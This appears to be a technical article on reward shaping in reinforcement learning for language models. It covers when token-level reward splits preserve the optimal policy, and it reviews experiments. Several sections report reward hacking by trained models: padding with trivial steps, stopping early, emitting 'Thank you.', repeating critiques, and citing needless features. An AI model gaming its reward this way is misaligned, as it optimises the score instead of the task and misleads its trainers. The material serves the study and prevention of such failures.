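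## Which schemes fall outside the guarantee, and how far can they move the optimum?

Potential-based shaping with γ = 1 requires each response's token rewards to sum to its score plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Several popular dense rewards violate this condition, some slightly and others by an amount limited only by the maximum response length.

| Scheme | Why the total is wrong |
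|---|---|
| Attributions paid out as rewards | The attributions do not add up to the score |
| Splits that a program later clips or rescales | Nothing pays back what the program removed or added |
| Step scores summed over a response | Every extra step adds its own score |
| Bonuses written by people or language models | The bonuses reward behaviour, whatever the score is |

(Future-dependent rewards and mismatched discounts can cause trouble even when the totals are right.)

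### What a wrong total can cost

Let S(y) be the sum of the token rewards for response y, with γ = 1, and suppose that

S(y) = R(x, y) + c(x) + e(y), where e(y) lies between −ε and ε for every response.

Let π′ be the best policy for S and π* the best policy for R. Then

E[R under π′] ≥ E[S under π′] − c(x) − ε ≥ E[S under π*] − c(x) − ε ≥ E[R under π*] − 2ε.

The first inequality holds because S exceeds R + c by at most ε, the second because π′ is the best policy for S, and the third because S falls short of R + c by at most ε. The new optimum therefore loses at most 2ε of expected score.

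Since c(x) can be any constant, the smallest possible ε is half the gap between the largest and smallest values of S − R. In the two-token example, the bonus of 0.6 for writing D makes S − R equal to 0.6 for AD and BD and 0 for the other two responses, so ε is 0.3 and the loss can't exceed 0.6. The actual loss was 0.5, because the optimum moved from AC, where R is 1.5, to AD, where R is 1.0.

If the best response leads all others by more than 2ε, it stays the best. AC leads by 0.5, so it stays the best whenever ε is below 0.25.

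The KL penalty is identical under both rewards, so the same argument shows that the penalised objective also falls by at most 2ε. The odds between two responses are more sensitive and can change by a factor of up to exp(2ε/β), which is about 55 for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05.

ε is hard to measure because it has to cover every response the model could write. A sample of responses gives only a lower bound, and training then pushes the model towards the responses whose totals are most inflated. Small errors also add up, so an error of 0.01 per token comes to 5 over 500 tokens.

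### Attributions that do not add up

An attribution method estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. The methods that need the least compute use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the full change in the input gives a first-order estimate, which is exact only if the rate stays constant throughout the change.

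*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats a standard counterexample, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises F from 0 to 1, but F is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate based on it is also 0. If a reward model's output levels off in the same way for very good responses, the estimates might add up to only 0.9 for AC but to the full 1.0 for AD. A trainer who used them as rewards would then make AD the best response.

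Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates gradients along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, so the attributions add up to the actual output minus the baseline output. Splitting a reward across tokens this way leaves the optimum unchanged if the baseline output depends only on the prompt.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) explains why LIME's attributions can also fail to add up to the model's output. Only Shapley values satisfy this property together with two others. LIME's regression uses settings chosen by rule of thumb, and with those settings it does not recover the Shapley values.

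Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use a first-order estimate but pass it through a softmax. They define a token's influence as the drop in the score when a padding token replaces it. Computing this exactly would take one run of the reward model per token, while the gradient estimates all the influences at once. For a response of N tokens, token i then receives

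R + ωR × (softmax share of token i), with ω = 0.6 by default.

The softmax shares sum to 1 however inaccurate the estimates are, so the gradient's errors affect only which tokens get the credit. But the formula gives every token the whole of R in addition to its share, so the token rewards add up to (N + ω)R, not exactly to the original reward R as Wu and colleagues write. The shares alone would add up to R with ω = 1. With ω = 0.6, a ten-token response that scores 1.0 gets a total of 10.6, and a twenty-token response that scores 0.8 gets 16.48.

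A learner that summed these rewards would therefore favour long responses whenever scores are positive. The training procedure instead multiplies each token's reward by a coefficient and adds the result to that token's advantage. Han and Hu's derivation shows that giving every token the whole score in this way is the ordinary policy gradient for that score, so the first term has no built-in preference for length. The second term is a future-dependent weight on the update and is usually small. In a 500-token response with equal influences, it adds 0.12% of R to each token.

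The method still changes the target because it adds R, a score from a model that rates the reasoning, to a separate reward for a correct answer. Two correct responses that would tie under the answer check no longer tie.

### Changing the rewards after the split

A split can start with the right totals and lose them when the training program changes the token rewards. Suppose the trainer uses RED, which gives each token the change in the reward model's score, and the score rises from 0.2 before B to 1.6 after it, which is far too high. B gets 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. The next token's negative reward, −1.2 for C or −1.0 for D, cancels the excess. If the program replaces every negative reward with 0, the excess stays in the total.

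| Response | Score | RED total | Total without negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| AD | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| BC | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| BD | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

BC and BD are now tied for best, and a policy that writes BC loses 1.1 points of score. The values of S − R range from −0.2 to 1.0, so ε is 0.6 and the bound is 1.2. Misleading readings are harmless in RED only because later tokens can receive negative reward.

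An upper limit on token rewards can do similar damage. With a limit of 1 per token, the sparse reward would give AC and AD 1.0 each, so they would tie. RED's original rewards for AC, 0.7 and 0.6, are both under the limit, so the same limit can be harmless for one split of the reward and harmful for another.

Whitening subtracts the batch average μ from every token reward and divides by the standard deviation. The division doesn't change the optimum unless there is a KL penalty. The subtraction can change it, because it lowers a response's total reward by μ for each token. If μ is 0.05, a ten-token response that scores 1.0 drops to 0.5, and a twenty-token response that scores 1.2 drops to 0.2, so the worse response now scores higher. When μ is negative, the subtraction favours longer responses instead. Normalising the whole-response scores before splitting them avoids this, because every response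 then loses the same amount.

A trainer who clips token rewards can restore the guarantee by setting the last token's reward so that the total equals the score, as long as the rewards are prefix-only. This would restore the deductions for C and D in the two-token table, while in a longer response it would postpone any clipped deductions to the last token.

### Summed step scores

A process reward model scores each step of reasoning. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used one to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5, and each step earned a score of up to 1. Six trivial steps that score 0.9 each would add 5.4, more than a correct answer earns. A response can keep adding such steps, so only the maximum length limits ε.

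The model learned to pad its responses. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93. The response earned a return of 146.42. As responses grew longer during training, steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

Gao and colleagues compared several repairs. The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark when the model always picks its most probable token.

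| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Plus summed step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% |
| Plus normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% |
| Plus normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% |
| Plus Clip | 30.30% |
| Plus Delta | 30.68% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Normalising only delayed the collapse. A likely reason is that a trivial step with an above-average score still adds to the total after normalisation.

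Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 receives 0 and one that scores 0.2 receives −0.7. Padding can no longer raise the total reward, but a necessary step that scores below η still lowers it, so Clip also falls outside the guarantee.

Delta gives each step its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. The scores telescope, so the total is the first step's score plus the reward for a correct answer. The first step's score varies by at most 1 between responses, so the bound limits the loss to 1 point out of 5, or 20 percentage points of accuracy.

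That limit applies to a learner that maximises the total reward. Delta's rewards depend on the following step, and the reward-to-go at each step before the last is that step's score plus the reward for a correct answer. A learner that uses the reward-to-go could therefore trade some accuracy for a higher step score at every step.

Potential-based shaping would reverse Delta's sign. It would reward each step with its score minus the previous step's score, and subtract the last potential at the end. The step scores would then have no effect on which step is best. Under Delta they do have an effect, so the process reward model influences the target by design.

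### Taking the minimum, and other repairs

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of gaming a sum. In one response to a geometry problem, three steps that planned the solution scored 2.71 in total, and the six steps that carried it out, with mistakes, scored −0.17. The total would have been higher if the model had stopped after the plan. The model learned to stop there, and training on summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

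Their remedy is to reward a response according to its worst step. They multiply each step's score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/0.1), with the weights summing to 1, so most of the weight falls on the lowest score. An extra step cannot raise the minimum, so padding a response barely increases its reward. This version reached an average of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on answer checks alone. On one benchmark, it matched the accuracy of training on answer checks alone with about 30% as many training steps.

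Those averages come from the best checkpoint of each run. Around step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to write "Thank you." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, whose score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it. The minimum also favors these responses, because a response that attempts nothing contains no badly scored step. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

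Averaging the step scores doesn't prevent padding either. If three of four steps are correct, the average is 0.75, and adding 16 trivial correct steps raises it to 0.95. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models whose reward was 40% step average and 60% overall verdict padded their responses this way, breaking simple operations into more and more sub-steps. Under a different reward without a penalty on steps, responses collapsed to a single step instead.

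The same problem arises in other tasks. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned a process reward for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. In response, the researchers told the similarity judge to check for repetition first.

*Cliff* (2026) derives when lengthening a wrong response raises its total credit. The method gives each token before the first mistake a credit of λA − b, where A is the advantage of a correct response, λ is the fraction of it credited, and b is a per-token deduction. Adding valid steps therefore raises the total when λA exceeds b. Preventing this with b around 0.05 would require a very small λ, and the main experiments set λ to 0. The paper adds that a longer valid run is a problem only if the extra tokens are padding,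 since real progress deserves credit.

Controlling the number of steps does not help if the scores are easy to game. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained models against process reward models and obtained nearly perfect step scores while accuracy stagnated. It attributes 43% of the reward gain to changes in style.

### Bonuses written by people or language models

A designer who rewards behaviour that looks useful usually doesn't plan what the rewards will add up to. If a response can earn a bonus b at most n times, S − R varies by at most nb, so with γ = 1 the loss is at most nb.

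Wang and colleagues use rewards written by a language model, which carry no guarantee of policy invariance. They warn especially about bonuses given at every step, which can favour delaying the end of the task. At their discount of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per step adds up to a discounted total of 2 if the agent can collect it forever, so it can outweigh a reward of 1 for finishing.

One method tests each reward function in short training runs to check whether the agent is collecting bonuses without making progress. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns the language model that this may be happening. In a task with a locked corridor, success rose from 31.2% with a reward function written in one attempt to 86.7% after up to three revisions.

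Much of that benefit may come from better instructions. When revised and one-attempt rewards were produced with the same task description and list of common faults, none of six comparisons between them was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Human-written rewards also have no guarantee, but they did less harm in the lava task, where the success rate was 63.1%, close to the rate without shaping.

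A trainer can also learn the extra reward and push it towards the potential-based form. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this with a "conservation loss", the average squared distance between the learned reward and the nearest reward of that form. The loss ended at 0.0034, and the paper estimates that the remaining error could change the ranking by at most 0.001.

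An average squared error of 0.0034 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06 per response, or 0.017 after the paper's shaping weight of 0.3. The bound depends on the largest error in any response's total, which an average doesn't limit. If that largest error were 0.0034, the bound would limit the loss to 0.002.

A more serious problem is that the paper's version of the form does not set the terminal potential. With γ = 1, any scoring of finished responses then fits the form exactly, even one that makes AD the best response. The conservation loss could therefore be 0 while the optimum changes. Requiring a terminal potential of 0 would make the learned reward the same for every response to a prompt, so it could no longer separate good responses from bad ones, which is the purpose of the rest of its training.

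### When a different optimum is welcome

The paper calls its leftover bias beneficial, and it may be right. The shaping network is trained on preferred and rejected responses, so it acts as a second reward model. Adding it to GRPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 84.3% to 90.8%, as judged by a separate language model. If the first reward model's scores are flawed, adding a second can move the optimum closer to what people want.

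In the two-token example, if people preferred AD, the "harmful" bonus of 0.6 for D would lead to the right response. A small change can't do this, because AD overtakes AC only if ε is at least 0.25.

In mathematics experiments, Wu and colleagues report 48.0% accuracy with the answer check alone, 50.6% after adding the process reward model's score, and 53.8% with their token rewards. No policy can answer more of the training problems correctly than one that is optimal for the answer check, so the gain must come from faster learning or better performance on new problems.

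A trainer can try to get this benefit early and then return to the original target. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), models learned to edit video by calling software tools. With a fixed weight on the process reward, the outcome reward began to fall after update 30, and models kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced both problems. The average score on three types of task was 0.568, close to the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone. On a fourth, the improvement over the untrained model was 0.141 rather than 0.050.

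Some researchers give up exact invariance for stability. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They used a discount of 0.99 in the return but 1 in the shaping term. They acknowledge that this sacrifices policy invariance, but report much faster and more stable training than with the correct discount. Even with the mismatched discounts, training was less sensitive to the weights on the potential differences than to the weights on ordinary bonuses, although the potential differences sped up learning only slightly.

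A trainer can't tell from the training reward whether a new optimum is better. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and the program identifies which features of the request mattered. One imperfect checker rewarded explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision, but did not penalise unnecessary features. During training on this checker, its score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three would have been enough. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871.

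Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested the checkers on pairs of explanations with known true scores. The checker that ignored padding ranked the worse explanation higher about 21% of the time, counting ties as half. Training on checkers that mostly preserved the ranking, including a language-model judge, did no harm. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other models and settings, training on the checker that ignored padding produced a lower true score than training on the exact reward in all ten runs, but the size of the gap did not replicate.

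## What does an unchanged optimum promise about an actual training run?

Policy invariance is about where training would end with unlimited samples and a perfect optimizer. A real run starts from a particular language model, estimates gradients from a limited number of responses, and stops long before trying every option. So two rewards with the same optimum can produce very different models.

### A head start for Q-learning

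For one simple learner, we know exactly what shaping changes. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching s′, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size η controls how far the entry moves. In 2003, Wiewiora proved that adding a fixed potential to the rewards has the same effect on this learner as adding Φ(s) to its starting table.

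The two-token example illustrates this with two learners. One receives the shaped rewards and starts with a table of zeros. The other receives the original rewards and starts with a table that holds Φ(s) for every action in state s. The potential Φ is the reward model's score, which is 0.2 for the prompt, 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B. Both learners then see the response AC, with η = 0.5 and γ = 1.

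| Table entry | Shaped rewards, before and after | Original rewards, before and after | Difference throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at the prompt | 0 → 0.35 | 0.2 → 0.55 | 0.2 |
| C after A | 0 → 0.3 | 0.9 → 1.2 | 0.9 |

The entries keep the same difference because the bracket in the update has the same value for both learners. The shaping term adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to one learner's reward, and the other's higher starting values add the same amount to the rest of its bracket. Within a state s, the two learners' entries differ by Φ(s) for every action, so both learners rank the actions identically and, given the same random draws, choose the same ones.

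A and B both start at 0.2 in the unshaped table, so the potential gives A no advantage at first. After one try of each, A is at 0.55 and B is at 0.35, because the text after A has the higher reading. If the readings had been wrongly reversed, B would have had the higher value at that point, and later samples would have had to correct the error.

A similar equivalence holds for the critic, the network that estimates V in PPO. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's result implies that a trainer who doesn't rescale the rewards can keep the sparse reward and add Φ(s) to the critic's output instead. RED with γ = 1 is therefore equivalent to ordinary PPO with a critic that starts from the reward model's score for the partial response and learns a correction to it. How much this helps depends on how well the partial score predicts the final one.

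### What the potential does to advantage estimates

Shaping leaves exact advantages unchanged, but PPO has to estimate them. Its estimator sums the critic's one-step errors, multiplying each later error by another factor of γλ, where λ ranges from 0 to 1. Once the critic has learned to output V − Φ, the estimates match those without shaping, whatever the value of λ.

Before the critic has learned this, shaping changes the estimate at token aₜ by

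−Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²Φ(sₜ₊₃) + …].

The first term is the same for every token the model could write next, so it acts as a baseline and can't bias the gradient. The second term gives extra credit to tokens that lead to text with a high potential. This bias is temporary and can help or hurt.

Suppose the critic outputs the correct values for the coin-flip policy under the sparse reward, and the trainer switches to RED's rewards without adjusting it. The average estimates for the first token are then:

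| Setting | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact advantage | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.75 |
| λ = 0 | 1.075 | −0.075 | 1.15 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.220 | −0.550 | 0.77 |
| λ = 1 | 0.175 | −0.575 | 0.75 |

The gap includes the whole 0.4 difference between the two readings at λ = 0, but only a twentieth of it at λ = 0.95. The effect builds up in longer responses. If one choice keeps the potential 1 point higher for the next 20 tokens, its estimate rises by 0.64 at λ = 0.95.

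When γ and λ are both 1, the second term vanishes and the potential is only a baseline. Each token's reward-to-go changes from R to R − Φ(sₜ), which does not change the expected gradient. A potential close to the expected score reduces noise in the gradient estimate, but a poor one can increase it.

Redistributing the reward across tokens has no effect on the updates if the algorithm credits every token with the whole return. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) does this in its usual form, where the baseline is the average total reward of the other responses to the same prompt. RED then produces exactly the same updates as the sparse reward.

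### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, but many trainers would like to improve the potential as they collect data. According to Forbes and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that also depend on time. The shaping term becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where the learner is in state s at time t and in state s′ at time t′.

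Müller and Kudenko rely on this extension. They ask a vision-language model which of two images is closer to the goal, fit a potential to its answers, and keep refitting it throughout training. *Length Value Model* instead recommends fitting the potential and then freezing it, because the standard guarantee does not directly cover a potential that changes with the policy.

The cancellation requires only that each visited state's potential stay fixed within a response. If the potential after A is 0.9 when the model writes A and a refit raises it to 1.1 before the next token, the response gains 0.9 and loses 1.1. Responses that start with A then lose 0.2 for a reason unrelated to their quality. Using one version of the potential for the whole response avoids this, and the trainer can still change versions between responses.

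A trainer must also compute a batch's rewards before refitting the potential on that batch. Otherwise, the potential's value for an unfinished text can depend on how that response ended, not just on the text so far.

Even when these conditions hold, a potential that changes with the policy makes shaped returns useless for comparing policies. Suppose Φ always equals the current policy's expected score from each unfinished text. The coin-flip policy then has a shaped return of 0.875 − 0.875 = 0, and a policy that always writes AC has 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. Each update still points towards higher scores, provided the program holds Φ fixed while it computes the gradient. But the theorem compares policies under one reward, and here each policy has its own, so progress is visible only in the original score.

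Refitting the potential also changes the critic's target from V minus the old potential to V minus the new one. Until the critic learns the new target, the difference adds error to the advantage estimates when λ is below 1. Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored shaping rewards after each refit, which keeps the rewards consistent but doesn't update the critic. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still unresolved how fast a reward can adapt without destabilizing the learner.

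### Faster learning, with an unstable ranking

Chan and colleagues compared their attention shares with the sparse reward and an even split on three tasks. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model to answer requests. They kept each response's total reward and the PPO settings the same across methods. Cao and colleagues tested Shapley shares on similar tasks, using a 1-billion-parameter model for summaries and five random seeds for each method.

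The first set of numbers below is the average reward during training, which depends on both how fast the reward rises and the level it finally reaches. The second is the average score on test prompts after training.

| Task | Study | Sparse | Even split | Proposed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Chan et al., during training | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | Chan et al., during training | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
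| Dialogue | Chan et al., during training | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Film reviews | Cao et al., after training | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | Cao et al., after training | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | Cao et al., after training | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The proposed split ranks first in every row. On film reviews, runs with attention shares reached the sparse runs' best level in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, however, the 95% confidence intervals reported by Chan and colleagues overlap.

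Results for the even split differ between the two studies. On film reviews, it does worse than the sparse reward in the first study and better in the second, while on dialogue the results are reversed. Cao and colleagues used the earlier study's code for both tasks. The reversal may be due to the different measures the two studies report, but one experiment is clearly not enough to establish small differences between splits.

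Response length seems to affect whether training stays stable. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, up to 140 to 160 tokens, some of the runs with sparse rewards failed. Those that succeeded did about as well as runs with shorter reviews. Training stayed stable with every dense reward, including the even split, which has no information about which tokens matter. Chan and colleagues did little tuning, so better settings might have prevented the failures.

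Automatic judges also preferred responses from the models with better reward scores. On dialogue, a judge chose the attention-trained model's response over the sparse-trained model's 69.3% of the time. Shapley-trained models beat sparse-trained ones in 61.2% of comparisons on summaries and 56.3% on dialogue. However, Shapley values take time to compute. In a comparison with one run per method, token-level Shapley shares yielded less reward per GPU hour than attention shares, while phrase-level Shapley shares yielded more than the baselines.

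Chan and colleagues suggest that dense rewards help because the critic learns faster, and they report a much lower critic loss, as do Koo and colleagues. Some of this drop is automatic. With λ = 1 and a sparse reward, the critic has to predict R at every token. If R is split evenly across the tokens, the critic has to predict only the part still to come, which shrinks to almost nothing by the end. For responses of equal length, this cuts the mean squared error of a critic that predicts from the average score alone by about two-thirds, even though its predictions are no better.

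### RED, and a reversal for attention

Li and colleagues tested RED on question answering and summaries. The table gives average reward-model scores on test prompts.

| Task and model | Before training | Sparse PPO | Attention shares | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | −1.014 | 4.155 | not reported | 4.504 |
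| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | −3.022 | 0.623 | not reported | 1.668 |

RED has the highest score in every row, although the margin on LLaMA-7B summaries is tiny and the results have no error bars. Attention shares did worse than the sparse reward in all four comparisons, and LLaMA3-8B trained on them was no better at answering questions than before training. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't accurately reflect which tokens earned the score. Bias from future-dependent rewards could also be the cause, and their experiment doesn't separate the two. Either way, attention shares with the right totals have the same optimum as the sparse reward, but training on them still gave worse results.

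A third task combined a reward for helpfulness with a cost for harm, and training maximized half the difference between them in three pairs of runs. Based on the reported averages, RED raised this combined reward from 0.50 to 0.65 in one pair, but lowered it from 7.66 to 7.50 in another and from 0.24 to 0.11 in the third.

The third pair used RLOO, and so did some of the question-answering runs, where RED raised LLaMA-7B's score from −0.079 to 0.253. RED should make no difference in the usual form of RLOO, which credits every token with the whole return. Either this implementation credits tokens differently, or the gap comes from randomness between runs.

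Li and colleagues also added random noise to RED's token rewards and subtracted the total noise at the last token. The noise was as large as the rewards' typical variation within a response, yet RED still beat the sparse reward. The guarantee covers this noise because the noise doesn't depend on later tokens and cancels by the end. The result also suggests that a gain doesn't require exact token credit.

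### One optimum, many scores

Koo and colleagues compared several splits on two dialogue datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Some runs used SHAP or LIME shares with hand-picked weights, and others weights from the Bayesian search. The win rates are adjusted for length and measured against the model before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | HH-RLHF score | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback win rate |
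|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – |
| Sparse | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, searched | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, searched | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

Koo and colleagues did not expect large gains from SHAP or LIME explanations alone, and on HH-RLHF both scored slightly below the sparse reward. The best results came from searching over mixtures of the two. But the search ran 25 short training trials, and training could continue from the best checkpoint so far, so some of the improvement may come from extra training and checkpoint selection.

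The run that added attention to the mixture scored 0.84 lower on HH-RLHF than the run without it, and lower than the run with the sparse reward, even though the search could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues attribute this to too few trials for the larger search. Every trained model in the table had a reward with the same totals, so the spread from 5.74 to 6.58 comes entirely from how training went.

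### Grid worlds, where the best route is known

Forbes and colleagues could check whether a bonus led to a worse policy, because the shortest route in their grid worlds is easy to find. In the key-and-door task, the exploration bonus shrinks each time the agent revisits a state. The table shows the average number of steps per attempt at the end of training, where each attempt is limited to 640 steps. The two harder settings use γ = 0.995 and differ in the size of the bonus.

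| Reward | Easier setting, γ = 0.99 | Harder, smaller bonus | Harder, larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Bonus taken back at the end | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| Same, after subtracting the average bonus | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Bonus taken back after ten steps | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Bonus taken back after one step | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 |

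In the harder settings, the agent needed a bonus to find the goal, and taking each bonus back after ten steps removed the delay that the plain bonus caused. Taking all the bonuses back at the end has the same guarantee of an unchanged optimum, but the agent almost never reached the goal, probably because the large deduction at the last step taught it to avoid finishing. Subtracting the average bonus from each step made the deduction smaller and fixed the problem.

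A second task was to find a 13-step route along a cliff using tabular Q-learning, with ten runs per method. Without a bonus, the learner found the route in about 500 episodes. With an unprotected bonus for unfamiliar states, it took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards and still settled on a longer route. The protected versions that subtracted the average bonus learned about as quickly as the learner with no bonus. On a longer version of the cliff, the final routes of all the methods differed by at most about one step.

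### Why benchmark scores cannot test invariance

If two rewards have the same optimum, the best possible model is the same for both. So when a Shapley-trained model scores 9.27 and a sparse-trained one 6.86 at a similar KL divergence, the sparse run did not reach the best policy for its own reward. In discussing their results, Chan and colleagues say they expect the optimal policies to perform equally well, but that gradient training can get stuck at a local optimum and a denser reward may help it reach a better one.

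Chan and colleagues used the same KL divergence target for every method. Training programs with such a target usually adjust β, the weight on the KL penalty, during training, so two runs can end up with different objectives even when their rewards are equivalent.

Equal scores would not confirm invariance either, since two runs can stop at the same level for unrelated reasons. To test the claim, researchers have to know the optimum under each reward. They did not know both optima in any of the language-model experiments. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token responses, too many to check one by one.

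### A process small enough to enumerate

A researcher could instead use a process small enough to solve exactly. With three ordinary tokens, an end-of-sequence token and a limit of six tokens, there are 1,093 possible responses and 364 states in which the model has a choice. A program can score every response and calculate the best policy exactly. The end-of-sequence token lets responses differ in length, and some faults appear only when they do.

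The test should include a KL penalty, so that each reward has a single target that gives every response a definite probability. The program would calculate this target for the sparse reward and for each split, then compare the two distributions. Next, it would train a policy with one adjustable number per state and token, using exact gradients averaged over all 1,093 responses. This removes sampling noise, limited network capacity and critic errors, which leaves only the reward and the update rule. The theory predicts these results:

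| Reward | Target, by enumeration | Training on whole returns | Training on reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | Unchanged | Reaches the original target | Reaches the original target |
| Attention, Shapley or even shares | Unchanged | Reaches the original target | Can settle elsewhere |
| Friendliness potential left in at the end | Changed | Reaches the changed target | Reaches the changed target |
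| Bonus for one particular token | Changed | Reaches the changed target | Reaches the changed target |

The last two rows check that the test can detect a violation. The researcher would repeat the procedure with many sets of scores, because the best response can stay the same by chance even under a faulty reward.

A second stage would bring back sampled responses and a learned critic, and count how many samples each split needs to come within a fixed distance of the target. Testing accurate, useless and misleading potentials would measure the speedup shaping is meant to provide, separately from the guarantee. This stage would also catch programming errors, such as a deduction that lands on a padding token, because they would make the policy settle on the wrong probabilities however long it trained.
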